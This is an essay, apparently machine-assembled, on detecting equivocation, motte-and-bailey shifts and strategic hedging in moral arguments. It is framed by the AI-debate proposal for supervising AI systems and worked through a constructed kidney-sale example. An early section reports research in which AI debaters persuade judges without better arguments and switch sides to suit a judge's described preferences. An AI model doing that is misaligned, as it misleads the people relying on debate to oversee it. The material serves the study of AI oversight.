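# Detecting equivocation, strategic hedging and motte-and-bailey shifts in AI moral argument

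## Three ways a debater can avoid refutation

A debater can avoid refutation by equivocating, making a motte-and-bailey shift, or hedging strategically. To equivocate is to use a word in two senses when the argument needs it to have only one. In a motte-and-bailey shift, the speaker makes a strong claim, swaps it for a weaker one when somebody objects, and later returns to the strong claim. Strategic hedging means qualifying a claim to avoid refutation rather than to report real uncertainty. People have studied such tricks since Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations*. This study has a new practical use because AI researchers have proposed supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a judge, and some of those arguments would be about moral questions.

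### Debate without an answer key

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game between two AI systems, the debaters. Each answers the same question, and they then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins and the other loses. The proposal's promise depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving et al. say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

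The judge does not need to know the subject. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has one small point to weigh at each step. If the first debater instead responds to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", that debater should lose, because the switch concedes that Bali beat Alaska. The method therefore requires debaters to keep their claims fixed long enough for an opponent to rebut them.

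A small experiment in the same paper suggests how much this matters. Two programs were given a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels, one at a time, to an automatic judge that received no other information. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. When the dishonest program had to name its digit before play began, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. When the dishonest program didn't have to commit, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest program won 74.4% of the time. With four pixels the drop was larger, from 85.2% to 59.7%. These percentages should not be applied to moral arguments in English, but even well outside this toy case, a falsehood is plausibly easier to defend if the speaker can decide later which falsehood it was.

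On moral questions, researchers also lack an answer key for scoring the judge. When debaters argue about facts, researchers can look up the answer afterwards and count how often the judge got it right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested debate on contested factual claims such as those about COVID-19, reports 70.1% accuracy for human judges and 78.5% for language models judging with assigned personas. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had no accuracy figure to report in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* because they used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer to consult.

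Carro and colleagues measured persuasion. They first asked four language models for their views on 300 questions, repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer under rewording. The models then debated each other, three turns a side, with a weaker model as judge. Debaters persuaded the judge more often when they argued for the view they had held beforehand. Yet when another model compared arguments in pairs, it rated those against the debater's own view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. Both verdicts came from language models, so the finding is weak evidence about human judges, and the systems are now more than a year old. It does show that a debater can win a moral debate without making the better arguments. Carro and colleagues also found that debaters who read a description of the judge tended to pick the side that judge would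 favour over the side they had preferred. It would not be surprising if debaters also worded their claims to suit the judge.

Irving and colleagues wrote that one can believe debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken moral sentiment that no argument changes. The judge in a moral debate therefore has to go by how each side argues, checking whether the reasons support the claim and whether the debater's final claim is the one they made at the start.

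### One word in two senses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the stock example of equivocation: death is the end of life, and the end of life is happiness, so death and happiness are the same thing. "End" means ceasing in the first premise and purpose in the second. The repeated phrase makes the two premises look connected when they are not.

An argument can contain an ambiguous word without being equivocal. In *On Equivocation*, Stoneham (2003) imagines a biology teacher who argues that bats are mammals and bats fly, so some mammals fly. "Bat" has two meanings, but the teacher has done nothing wrong. If the second premise were "bats have handles", the argument would fail. Stoneham places the fault in the speaker's reasons rather than in the logic, because whichever single meaning the speaker gives the word, there is one premise he has no reason to assert.

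That account explains why the equivocations worth worrying about are hard to spot. Stoneham adapts a political example in which a speaker argues that equality between all people is impossible because of unavoidable individual differences, that socialism presupposes equality between all people, and that socialism is therefore mistaken. "Equality" can mean sameness of outcome or equal treatment. Neither premise is absurd in the way that a mammal with a handle is, and a reader cannot tell from the argument alone whether the speaker has equivocated, because that depends on the reasons she would give for each premise.

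In a debate the move usually follows a common scheme. The debater asserts an ambiguous claim X in support of a conclusion Y, and X has two readings:

- X1, which is true but does not support Y;
- X2, which supports Y but is false.

If the opponent attacks X, the debater defends the reading X1. If the opponent grants X and attacks the step from X to Y, the debater defends the step from the reading X2. Each reply is sound on its own, so an opponent who has room for only one objection will get a good answer, even though no single reading survives both objections. The scheme requires X2 to be false, which a judge without an answer key can rarely establish for a moral claim. A workable substitute, drawn from Stoneham's account, is to define X2 as the reading for which the debater has no reason to give.

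Payment for kidneys supplies a moral case. The argument below is a constructed example, not a quotation from any real debate. A debater who opposes payment argues:

1. Payment for a kidney coerces poor sellers.
2. Coerced consent is invalid.
3. So the consent of poor sellers is invalid.

"Coerce" may mean "threaten", or it may mean "leave no acceptable alternative". The first, narrower sense is better established in philosophy. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. It adds that a patient's consent to a medical procedure is invalid if it was coerced, which is premise 2 in the "threaten" sense. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, reports that the vast majority of philosophical accounts follow Robert Nozick's 1969 work and tie coercion to threats that put pressure on another person's will.

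The wide sense of "coercion" also appears in serious scholarship. Anderson's *Coercion in Employment* examines whether employers coerce their workers, for instance by refusing them bathroom breaks. That question arises from a dispute about the freedom of people who have no good alternative to working for someone else. In *Just Bargains*, Gauthier writes that virtually all social theorists agree that consent to a coercive offer, such as "your money or your life", is not legitimate, but that they disagree about whether unequal bargaining conditions amount to coercion. The kidney argument depends on this disagreement going unnoticed.

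If "coerce" means "threaten", premise 2 is very hard to dispute, but premise 1 is false of an ordinary buyer, who offers money and threatens nobody. If it means "leave no acceptable alternative", premise 1 is plausible for the poorest sellers, although their poverty, rather than the payment, may be what leaves them without one. Premise 2 is then the claim in dispute. A debater who supports premise 1 with facts about poverty and premise 2 with cases of robbery at gunpoint is equivocating, because the two kinds of evidence rely on different senses of the word. Using the second sense throughout avoids equivocation, but the debater must then argue that a lack of alternatives invalidates consent, which is a contested moral claim.

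The other side has a matching argument, which trades on "free choice":

1. A poor person who sells a kidney makes a free choice.
2. A free choice gives valid consent.
3. So the consent of poor sellers is valid.

Here "free" may mean that nobody threatened the seller, or that the seller had acceptable alternatives. On the first meaning, premise 1 is true of the ordinary sale, but premise 2 then says that the absence of a threat is enough for valid consent, which the first debater denies. On the second, premise 2 is far easier to accept, but premise 1 is false of the sellers in question. Both debaters shift between these two standards, one through the word "coerce" and the other through "free". A judge who listens for a shift only in "coerce" will penalize one debater for a fault they share.

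### A strong claim with a weak one behind it

In a motte-and-bailey shift, a debater makes a strong, attractive claim that is hard to defend, then retreats under challenge to a weaker claim that is easy to defend. *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005) compares these claims to the two parts of a castle. The strong claim is the bailey, the pleasant land around the castle's mound, protected by a ditch that could hold off only a few raiders. The weaker claim is the motte, the mound with a dark, damp stone tower where the defenders withdrew from a serious attack until the attackers gave up.

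Shackel was criticizing postmodernist writers, and his paper is openly polemical. The term stayed in use after that dispute, partly through blog posts such as Scott Alexander's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), in which Alexander restates the idea for a general reader and counts the spread of the term among his blog's better achievements.

The simplest case is what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, a mildly ambiguous statement "by which an exciting falsehood may trade on a trivial truth". In 2014 he gave a moral example, "Morality is socially constructed", which sounds like radical relativism about right and wrong. The speaker then explains that by "morality" he means people's *beliefs* about right and wrong. Those beliefs are socially constructed in some sense, if only because people acquire so many of them through language, so the sentence is now true but trivial. A Troll's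 Truism does involve equivocation, because one sentence in effect carries both X1 and X2 from the scheme above.

Many people treat "motte-and-bailey" as another name for strategic equivocation, or as the name of a fallacy. Shackel rejected both uses in 2014, though he allowed that his own discussion of truisms might have encouraged them. He uses "fallacy" to mean an invalid argument, and a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims, not an argument. Retreating from the bailey to the motte need not be equivocation either, because it generally doesn't require any word to change its meaning. People commit fallacies when they exploit the doctrine, most crudely by presenting reasons for the motte as reasons for the bailey. If one believer advances the bailey while another defends the motte, neither has committed a fallacy, but the doctrine they both profess is still open to criticism.

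The kidney debate shows why Shackel's correction matters to a judge. The bailey is the claim that payment coerces poor sellers. Suppose the opponent asks who has threatened them, and the debater answers that poverty puts people under pressure. Nobody denies this, and the opponent moves on. Two turns later, the debater again concludes that payment coerces. The motte, "poverty puts people under pressure", does not contain the word "coerce" and is not ambiguous in any way that matters here, so a judge looking for a word with two senses would find nothing wrong. The judge can detect the fault only by comparing the claim the debater defended with the claim the debater later used.

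A debater can also create a motte by redefining a word. Shackel's example is Michel Foucault, who writes that truth is already power, and also that "truth" means a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Under that definition, his claims about truth become unremarkable observations about institutions. Shackel notes that an audience would not normally accept such a plain change of meaning, so the writer has to present it as the deeper content of the familiar concept. The same move is easy to make in moral argument. A debater might announce that coercion, properly understood, includes every pressure that poverty exerts, and then keep drawing the conclusions that people draw from coercion in the ordinary sense.

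Shackel calls the diagnosis of a motte-and-bailey doctrine "invariably fatal", which seems too strong, at least for a debater's position. Most positions worth arguing for include both a claim that is easy to defend (the motte) and a bolder one (the bailey), and there is nothing wrong with holding both. The bailey may even be true. Returning to the bailey after defending only the motte is what discredits the debater. A debater who openly gives up the bailey and doesn't return to it has simply changed position.

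### A claim too weak to test

The last move is hedging, in which a debater weakens a claim when someone objects to it. This requires neither an ambiguous word nor a second position. *Hedging as a Fallacy of Language* (Jason, 1988) introduces it with an exchange between two speakers. The first says that Henry is totally selfish, and the second objects that Henry once helped him find a job. The first then says that Henry is totally selfish about things that affect his wallet. When the second replies that Henry has often lent money to friends, the first says that Henry *can be* very selfish about such matters. That claim is true of nearly everybody, so it doesn't distinguish Henry from most people.

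Jason distinguishes two forms. In one, the speaker asserts a thesis T, meets evidence that refutes it, and substitutes a weaker thesis T′ that is consistent with the evidence. This tends to work because T′ looks like T. In the other, the speaker qualifies the claim so heavily from the outset that it does not apply to what it appears to apply to, or that no counterevidence could test it. Jason's example is a speaker who claims that "true" Christians seldom commit crimes and dismisses every counterexample as not a true Christian. This works until the audience notices that the claim is empty.

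He also lists the means of weakening a claim:

- adding words of degree, such as "somewhat" or "in some respects";
- narrowing the range of cases, as when "I will tell the truth" becomes "I will tell you the truth about this matter today";
- replacing a word with the mere denial of its opposite, so that "Kelly is bad" becomes "Kelly is not good", which leaves open that Kelly is neither;
- lowering the stated confidence, from "must" to "should" to "may".

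None of these is a fault in itself. People understate things to be polite or funny, and somebody who says "maybe I'm wrong, let me check" has backed down honestly. Jason holds that the honest course is to withdraw T explicitly, after which the speaker may argue for T′ as a separate claim.

Hedging of the first form resembles the motte-and-bailey shift, since in both the speaker answers an objection with a weaker claim. But Jason's speaker wanted only to appear to have held his ground, and having done that, he may never again say that Henry is totally selfish. In a motte-and-bailey shift, the debater still wants the strong claim and goes back to using it. The boundary is not sharp, because a weakened T′ can serve as a motte if the debater later resumes T.

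In the kidney debate, the hedged version is "payment may raise concerns about coercion". "May" lowers the confidence, but "raise concerns" is the bigger problem because it changes the subject from what payment does to sellers to what some people worry about. Even if an opponent proved that payment coerces nobody, the sentence would still be true, since at least one party to the debate has expressed the concern. Yet a judge may well think the debater has made a careful point against payment.

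Debate should not ban qualified answers, because some moral questions call for doubt. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, because debate would be useless if a debater could win on any question by pleading ignorance. The same condition separates the two kinds of hedge in the kidney case. A debater might say that it cannot tell whether payment coerces the poorest sellers, because it does not know how many of them would refuse the money if they had another way to pay their debts. This hedge names the missing fact, so the opponent can dispute whether the fact is missing or whether it matters.

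## Testing whether a moral word has changed its meaning

A questioner who suspects that a word has changed meaning can replace it with each of its possible meanings. Mac Neil (1993), in *The Fallacy of Equivocation*, uses a simple example: everything that runs has feet, rivers run, so rivers have feet. The second premise is false if "runs" means "moves on legs", and the first is false if it means "flows". This argument is easy to reject without a test, but the senses of a moral word are usually much closer together, so a reader can switch between them without noticing.

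### Substituting one sense at a time

The substitution test has four steps:

1. Write the argument out as premises and a conclusion, and mark every place where the suspect word occurs.
2. List the senses the word might have, each in words that do not include it or a close synonym.
3. Put each sense into each premise, and judge every resulting sentence on its own, ignoring the conclusion.
4. Look for a single sense on which all the premises are acceptable.

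If there is such a sense, the argument survives, whatever else the word can mean. If there isn't, but each premise is acceptable in some sense or other, the argument owes its appeal to the shift. For the argument against paying for kidneys, the test gives this table:

| Sense of "coerce" | Premise 1: payment for a kidney coerces poor sellers | Premise 2: coerced consent is invalid |
|---|---|---|
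| Threaten | "Buyers threaten poor sellers." False of an ordinary sale | "Consent given under threat is invalid." Very hard to dispute |
| Leave no acceptable alternative | "Poor sellers have no acceptable alternative to selling." Plausible for the poorest | "Consent is invalid if the person had no acceptable alternative." False as it stands |

Each row contains at least one unacceptable sentence, so someone who finds both premises convincing has probably read premise 1 as it appears in the bottom row and premise 2 as it appears in the top row.

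The wording of premise 1 in the bottom row is charitable because it doesn't blame payment for the lack of alternatives. A literal substitution gives "Payment leaves poor sellers no acceptable alternative", which is false, because an offer of money adds an option without removing any. A questioner should make repairs of this kind, since an objection that defeats only a clumsy paraphrase doesn't refute the argument. The repair also shows that the subject has changed from payment, which the debater set out to complain about, to poverty.

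The example of life-saving surgery supports the last cell. A woman with a burst appendix agrees to an operation. She will probably die without it, so she has no acceptable alternative. Nobody concludes that her consent is invalid, and a surgeon who refused to operate on that ground would be making a terrible mistake. A lack of acceptable alternatives therefore does not by itself invalidate consent.

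The debater can try to say what else is missing in the kidney case. One suggestion is that surgery benefits the patient, whereas losing a kidney harms the seller. Removing the kidney does harm the seller physically, but the seller may need the money more than the second kidney. The debater would also have to explain why harm makes consent invalid rather than just making the sale unwise. A more promising suggestion is that consent is invalid when somebody *takes advantage* of a person's lack of alternatives, as a surgeon would if he demanded the patient's house before operating. This is a third sense of "coerce", so the questioner should add a third row. Premise 1 now depends on whether a buyer who pays a fair price takes advantage of the seller, and premise 2 on whether taking advantage makes consent invalid or only makes the buyer's conduct wrong. Neither premise is absurd, so the debater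 still has a case, but it is harder to argue than the original seemed to be.

Surgery shows that a person without alternatives can give valid consent, but that isn't enough to support the opposing argument, that poor sellers make a free choice and a free choice gives valid consent. Valid consent requires more than the absence of a threat. For example, if a buyer lies to a seller about the medical risks, the seller's consent is defective even though nobody threatened them.

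Mac Neil describes an ideal version of the test, which starts from a lexicon of every meaning of every word. The questioner writes out every possible reading of each premise and keeps only those that are acceptable at first sight. The word has shifted if none of its meanings survives in both premises. He admits that nobody could compile such a lexicon. In practice the list of senses is always open to additions, and a missing sense might save the argument, so the debater must have a chance to propose it.

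A debater might instead reject every sense on the list because none of them feels like what he meant. Charles Stevenson considers a similar complaint about definitions of "good" in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*. He argues that a clearer question can replace an unclear one even if the two don't seem to mean the same thing, and he compares the unclear question to a child and the clearer one to the man the child becomes. On this view, a debater cannot dismiss a restatement just because it sounds different. He should say what it leaves out, which gives the questioner another sense to test.

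### When a double meaning is a fault

A word can change its meaning within an argument without making the argument invalid. In Mac Neil's example, a "short" is a small, strong drink, one can drink a small volume in a short time, and so one can drink a short in a short time. The conclusion still follows when the reader separates the two meanings. A questioner who finds a shift therefore still has to show that the argument depends on it.

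van Laar, in *Ambiguity in a dialectical perspective*, gives three conditions for this. He separates the reasons a debater offers from the *warrant*, the principle that links them to the conclusion. In the kidney argument, premise 1 is the reason and premise 2 acts as the warrant. A debater equivocates, relative to a particular opponent, if:

1. the opponent can distinguish several readings of the argument;
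2. the opponent would accept all the reasons on at least one reading, and would accept the warrant on at least one other;
3. the argument fails on whatever reading the debater chooses, because in the end the opponent rejects either a reason or the warrant.

The second condition explains why the argument looks good, and the third explains why it isn't. Van Laar borrows a phrase from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who says such an argument has either "bite" or "bearing", but not both. One can take "bite" to mean that the opponent has to accept the reasons, and "bearing" to mean that the reasons support the conclusion. The kidney argument has bite if the ambiguous word means "leave no acceptable alternative", and bearing if it means "threaten".

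Van Laar's own example comes from a Dutch court case. A man with a suspended licence had drunk some beer and wanted to move his car to a safer place. He walked beside it, pushing it with the engine running, and the police arrested him. Van Laar imagines his lawyer arguing that the man did not drive, and that only driving would justify a conviction. In the strict sense of "drive", he did not drive, but the law used the word more widely. In the wide sense, only driving would justify a conviction, but he did drive. This is the same pattern as in the kidney table.

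The lawyer in this story need not be dishonest. Van Laar supposes that the lawyer suspects an ambiguity but wrongly expects the judge to accept both the reason and the warrant in the strict sense. People can equivocate by accident when they misjudge what their listeners will grant, so the three conditions do not include intent. A judge who finds that a debater meets them can conclude that the argument fails, but not that the debater meant to mislead anyone.

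These conditions are hard to apply in a judged debate because they depend on what the opponent accepts, and an opponent who wants to win has a motive to accept nothing. She can make the third condition true just by refusing to grant that lack of alternatives ever matters to consent. The words "in the end" help, since they let the debater defend the reading first. It seems better still to ask what the judge would accept after hearing that defence.

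### Defending one sense in every premise

The third condition also protects a debater who uses the word in one sense throughout. If she always means "leave no acceptable alternative", the surgery case is a counterexample to her moral claim about consent, not proof that she has equivocated. She may have an answer to it, which the judge should weigh like any other moral argument.

Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970) contains an argument that shows how many such defences there can be:

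1. All acts prescribed by law are obligatory.
2. Failure to perform an obligatory act is to be disapproved.
3. So failure to perform an act prescribed by law is to be disapproved.

"Obligatory" may mean "legally required" or "morally required". If it means "legally required", premise 1 is trivially true, but premise 2 implies that breaking any law is wrong, including refusing to hand over fugitive slaves when the law requires it. If it means "morally required", premise 2 is easy to accept, but premise 1 implies that every legal duty is also a moral duty.

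This argument is more likely to fool someone than a pun is. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998) contrasts it with an example of Walton's, in which a speaker sends someone who needs money to the river because money is kept in a bank and a river has banks. No wider meaning of "bank" covers both senses, so a sentence that combines them, such as one that has a biologist and a banker both "working on a bank", sounds wrong. But it sounds natural to say that stopping at a red light and helping someone in need are both obligatory, because "obligatory" has a general sense that includes legal and moral duties. "Coerce" is similar. "The robber coerced him, and so did his debts" sounds a little rhetorical, but few listeners would ask whether the word had changed meaning. A judge therefore can't detect these shifts by how a sentence sounds and has to write out the senses.

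A debater accused of equivocation in Hamblin's argument has several replies. He can take "obligatory" in the moral sense and defend premise 1 by arguing that people have a moral duty to obey the law as such. Socrates defends something close to this in Plato's *Crito*. The debater can also say that he meant "obligatory" in the general sense, "required legally or morally". Premise 1 is then safe, but he still has to defend premise 2 against the case of bad laws. To make that easier, he can widen "disapproved" to cover legal as well as moral disapproval.

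*The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* treats this last combination as a reasonable defence, and the argument now works. But its conclusion is now only that breaking the law deserves moral or legal disapproval, which hardly anyone would have disputed. The debater has given up the interesting claim to save the argument, which is fine unless he later cites the argument as proof that breaking the law is immoral. A questioner should therefore substitute the chosen senses into the conclusion as well as the premises.

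Walton's work contains a bolder reply, which Mac Neil discusses. The debater declares that, for the purposes of the argument, "morally obligatory acts" and "acts prescribed by law" will mean the same thing. Mac Neil thinks the charge of equivocation must then remain unresolved until people agree about how to use "obligatory". But one can get further by carrying out the substitution. If "obligatory" just means "prescribed by law", premise 1 becomes "All acts prescribed by law are prescribed by law", and premise 2 becomes the conclusion, word for word, so the debater has escaped the charge of equivocation by assuming what he had to prove.

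Sometimes the moral disagreement is about whether a word's two meanings apply to the same things. Mac Neil considers the argument that killing a fetus is wrong because killing innocent human beings is wrong and a fetus is an innocent human being. Mary Anne Warren objected in 1973 that "human being" means "genetically human" in one premise and "member of the moral community" in the other. An opponent of abortion can answer that whatever is genetically human belongs to the moral community. If so, the two senses pick out the same beings and the shift doesn't weaken the argument. Mac Neil concludes that a charge of equivocation justifies rejecting an argument only when the change of meaning is not open to serious debate. In other cases, he thinks the charge is still worth making because it starts a discussion about the word.

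His condition is too lenient, since a debater who disputes every alleged shift could never lose on this ground. Van Laar's third condition avoids this problem. The judge can leave the meaning of "human being" undecided, let the debater choose a sense, and see what she then has to prove. If she chooses "genetically human", she has to show that killing anything innocent and genetically human is wrong. She can't do so by pointing out that everyone condemns murder, because the victims people have in mind are human in both senses. If she chooses "member of the moral community", she has to show that a fetus is one. The judge can use Warren's distinction to identify which claim needs support, but not to establish that the support is missing.

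### Barring the word

Substitution depends on a list of senses, but people often use a word competently without being able to define it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), proposes a method of elimination that needs no definitions. He designed it for verbal disputes, in which two people appear to disagree about the world but disagree only about a word. In William James's example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. The onlookers agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, but disagree about what "go round" means.

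The questioner first bars the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms. The two sides then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. By Chalmers's rough test, the new sentence is part of that dispute if agreeing that it is true would lead reasonable people in their position to agree that the old sentence is true, and likewise if they agreed that it is false. If the two sides find such a sentence, their dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. They can continue with the new sentence and repeat the procedure on any suspicious word in it. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal, apart from an exception discussed below.

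Suppose that one debater holds that payment coerces poor people who sell a kidney, and the other denies it. The questioner bars the words "coerce", "force" and "compel". Both debaters agree that the buyer threatens nobody and that the poorest sellers have no acceptable alternative. If they also agree about whether those sellers can give valid consent, they have been arguing about a label. More likely, they disagree about consent and should argue about that. The questioner can then bar "valid consent" too, and ask whether a surgeon may remove the kidney, or whether a seller who backs out on the morning of the operation must return the money.

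Chalmers notes that the method is also useful with a single speaker. For example, a compatibilist (someone who thinks free will is compatible with determinism) can be asked to state the view without using "free will". The method can therefore test for equivocation too. In the kidney argument, only the word "coerce" connects premise 1 to premise 2. A debater who can't use the word must write something like "Poor sellers have no acceptable alternative, and consent given under threat is invalid, so their consent is invalid". Any reader can then see the gap between having no acceptable alternative and being threatened.

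For disputes about what something *is*, Chalmers suggests a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one side defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and the other as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The questioner names these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and bars the word "freedom" without a subscript. The two sides may then disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If they instead agree about the value and consequences of both, they have little left to argue about.

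A debater may insist that there is still a question of whether freedom₁ or freedom₂ is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that, once two people agree about everything else, this question is about how a community uses the word, or should use it. He allows that such questions can matter a great deal. If a law forbids "coerced" sales, people's livelihoods depend on what the word covers. He also points out that counting an act as "torture" or "terrorism" can change how people feel about it, even after a philosopher has separated the word's senses.

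### Definitions that keep the blame

Moral words are especially prone to shifts in meaning because they can change people's feelings. In *Persuasive Definitions*, Stevenson (1938) distinguished a word's descriptive meaning (what it picks out) from its emotive meaning (the approval or disapproval it carries). A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but leaves the emotive meaning largely unchanged, so that people's approval or disapproval moves to whatever the word now describes.

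*Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, from the French research laboratory ICAR, summarizes Stevenson's example of a conversation about a mutual friend. One speaker says that the friend has little education, few literary references and no subtlety of mind, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other replies that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a far deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker doesn't deny any of the facts, but attaches the praise in "culture" to different qualities. Stevenson adds that people do this "consciously or unconsciously", so a persuasive definition, like an equivocation, need not be deliberate.

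A debater might say that a poor person's sale was coerced because "true" coercion includes every pressure of poverty. Listeners condemn coercion because they think of threats, so this definition may lead them to condemn a sale in which nobody was threatened. The questioner can test the argument by replacing "coercion" with a new, neutral phrase, such as acting "without acceptable alternatives". A subscript is less suitable because "coercion₂" still sounds like an accusation. If the debater can still explain why the seller's consent is invalid, the argument doesn't depend on the redefinition. If the conclusion seems convincing only when the word "coercion" returns, listeners were persuaded by the word's associations rather than by the argument.

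Some persuasive definitions are legitimate. For a long time, many legal definitions of rape excluded a husband who forced sex on his wife. Reformers wanted the condemnation to extend to him because the wrong lies in the lack of consent, and marriage does not supply consent. They could state that reason without using the word "rape". Chalmers allows for such projects under the heading of the ethics of terminology, which asks what a word ought to mean given its practical role. A debater can likewise propose a wider meaning for "coercion" if she argues for it openly and does not rely on evidence gathered for the narrower one.

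### Words that resist restatement

Elimination may seem to give the wrong result for the most basic moral words. Chalmers imagines a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagreeing about which acts are right while agreeing about every non-moral fact. When a questioner bars the word "right", they restate their disagreement as one about what people ought to do. When the questioner also bars "ought", they soon have no words left in which to disagree. The ordinary rule would class their dispute as verbal, but Chalmers thinks it is substantive and that they have only run out of vocabulary. He calls a concept *bedrock* if people can have substantive disputes about it that nobody can restate in more basic terms, and he suggests certain moral "oughts" as candidates.

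If a debater cannot restate a moral claim without the word "ought", that is weak evidence of a trick, because "ought" may be bedrock, meaning too basic to put in other terms. Debaters could easily abuse this exception by calling a favourite word bedrock and refusing to explain it. Chalmers thinks that people can seldom make this claim plausibly. If two people agree on everything about an object except whether it is a car, their disagreement is about the word "car". "Coerce" seems to be like "car", because the debaters could restate their dispute in terms of threats, alternatives and consent. After enough rounds, they might be left with a question they could not restate, which is whether the surgeon ought to operate.

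Even a basic moral word like "ought" can change meaning. "You ought to pay the fine" may mean that paying is morally required or that it will save you trouble, and a debater can move between the two. The substitution test can separate these senses without defining the moral one in simpler terms, as it did in Hamblin's argument, where the substitute "morally required" was itself a moral expression.

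Some philosophers reject the idea of bedrock. On one view, which Chalmers calls holistic, moral words form a web in which none is more basic than the others, so we could explain "ought" by "murder" just as well as the reverse. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against this. Some moral subjectivists object instead that when two people agree on all the non-moral facts, any remaining moral dispute is verbal, because each is speaking about different preferences. A judge can deal with equivocation without deciding between these views, because equivocation requires a shift in meaning within one debater's argument. Even if the subjectivists are right and two debaters mean different things by "ought", each may still use the word in one sense throughout.

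W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) suggests a different objection, which the same point helps answer. Gallie argued that people will always dispute the proper use of certain concepts, such as democracy, art and social justice, and can have good reasons on each side. Each of these concepts describes a valued achievement with many parts, which people can weigh differently and reinterpret as circumstances change. The rival users also look back to a shared model, and each claims to continue it best. Splitting "democracy" into democracy₁ and democracy₂ and declaring the matter closed seems to lose what the rivals were competing for.

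Chalmers could answer that the competition continues in different words, as a dispute about which arrangement deserves the support that people give to democracy. That is probably true in many cases, although a follower of Gallie would expect the rivals to disagree about the terms of that dispute as well. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. A judge who is too quick to call a dispute verbal therefore risks ending a real moral argument.

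A debater who shifts between senses of a word is still equivocating, even if the concept is contested. "Coercion" may well be a contested concept, with the robber's threat as the agreed example and economic pressure as the disputed one. A debater accused of using the wrong sense could fairly reply that philosophers have never agreed on what coercion is. But that reply doesn't explain why she used one sense to show that poor sellers are coerced and another to show that their consent is invalid.

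## Demanding a precise statement

A questioner may notice a shift in meaning only after she has agreed to every premise. In Hamblin's argument, for instance, she may have taken "obligatory" in the legal sense in one premise and the moral sense in the other. The conclusion follows by ordinary logic, and the debater can call her unreasonable for rejecting it. According to *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions*, several formal models of discussion give her no way to object at this point, so the debater wins easily.

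To fill this gap, Van Laar designed Ambiguity Dialectic, a set of rules for discussions in which a debater defends a thesis that a questioner doubts. The rules set out how the questioner can object to an ambiguous sentence, what she has to prove, and how the debater must then respond. They do not ban ambiguity outright, because a debater cannot always foresee how someone else will read his words. Van Laar compares an ambiguous assertion to a bad tackle in football, which breaks the rules but is still part of the game, whereas a player who closes off the goal with an extra net is no longer playing football.

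### The charge and the reply

Under these rules, a questioner who thinks the debater is unclear has to make an ambiguity criticism. She names a sentence S that he used, claims that it can express several propositions in this context, and writes each of them out as S1, ..., Sn. By contrast, "What do you mean by 'coerce'?" takes no effort to ask, and she could ask the same about every word of the answer. Writing the list commits her to its wording, so she may not later complain that S1 is ambiguous.

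The debater can accept the charge at once or test it first. For the test, van Laar imagines that both sides have an "utterance meaning machine", which takes S, the listed readings and the context, and gives one of two results:

- The result is negative if two of the readings mean the same thing, or if S cannot express one of them in this context. The questioner must withdraw the charge, and the debater may repeat his argument unchanged.
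- The result is positive in every other case, including when the language leaves the matter unsettled. The debater must then restate his argument.

Van Laar therefore resolves doubtful cases in the questioner's favor, because the debater is trying to persuade her and so has to fit his words to the way she understands them.

The debater restates his whole argument up to that point, replacing every occurrence of S. He may use the questioner's readings or supply his own, since she may have left out the one that makes his argument work. She can test his new wording or call it ambiguous too. Doubtful cases are now decided in his favor, but if his wording fails the test, he has to use hers.

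He may not assert S again until she withdraws the charge. If he does, van Laar no longer counts the exchange as a critical discussion. The restatement also replaces the contents of the debater's commitment store, the running record of what he has asserted, with the restated reasons and the warrants that link them to the conclusion. He no longer has to defend the original sentence, but he can't rely on it either.

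These rules also help against motte-and-bailey shifts and hedging. A disambiguation must rule out at least one reading of the original statement and add none. Suppose the questioner asks the debater to restate "payment for a kidney coerces poor sellers" and he answers "poverty puts people under pressure". His answer is a motte, because nobody would use the original sentence to make only that point. The hedge "payment may raise concerns about coercion" has the same defect. The questioner can reject either reply without showing that it is false, because neither is a reading of the original sentence.

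### The kidney argument under the rules

The argument against paying for kidneys might go like this:

1. The debater asserts that the consent of poor sellers is invalid, and the questioner asks why.
2. He answers that payment for a kidney coerces poor sellers. This commits him to that reason and to the warrant that, if payment coerces them, their consent is invalid.
3. She replies that his reason has two readings: "poor sellers accept payment because buyers threaten them" and "poor sellers accept payment because they have no acceptable alternative".
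4. Both are recognizable uses of "coerce", so he skips the test and restates the argument: poor sellers accept payment because they have no acceptable alternative, so their consent is invalid. The new reason and its warrant replace the old ones in his commitment store.
5. She grants the reason for the poorest sellers but challenges the warrant with the surgery case, where consent is valid despite the lack of alternatives.
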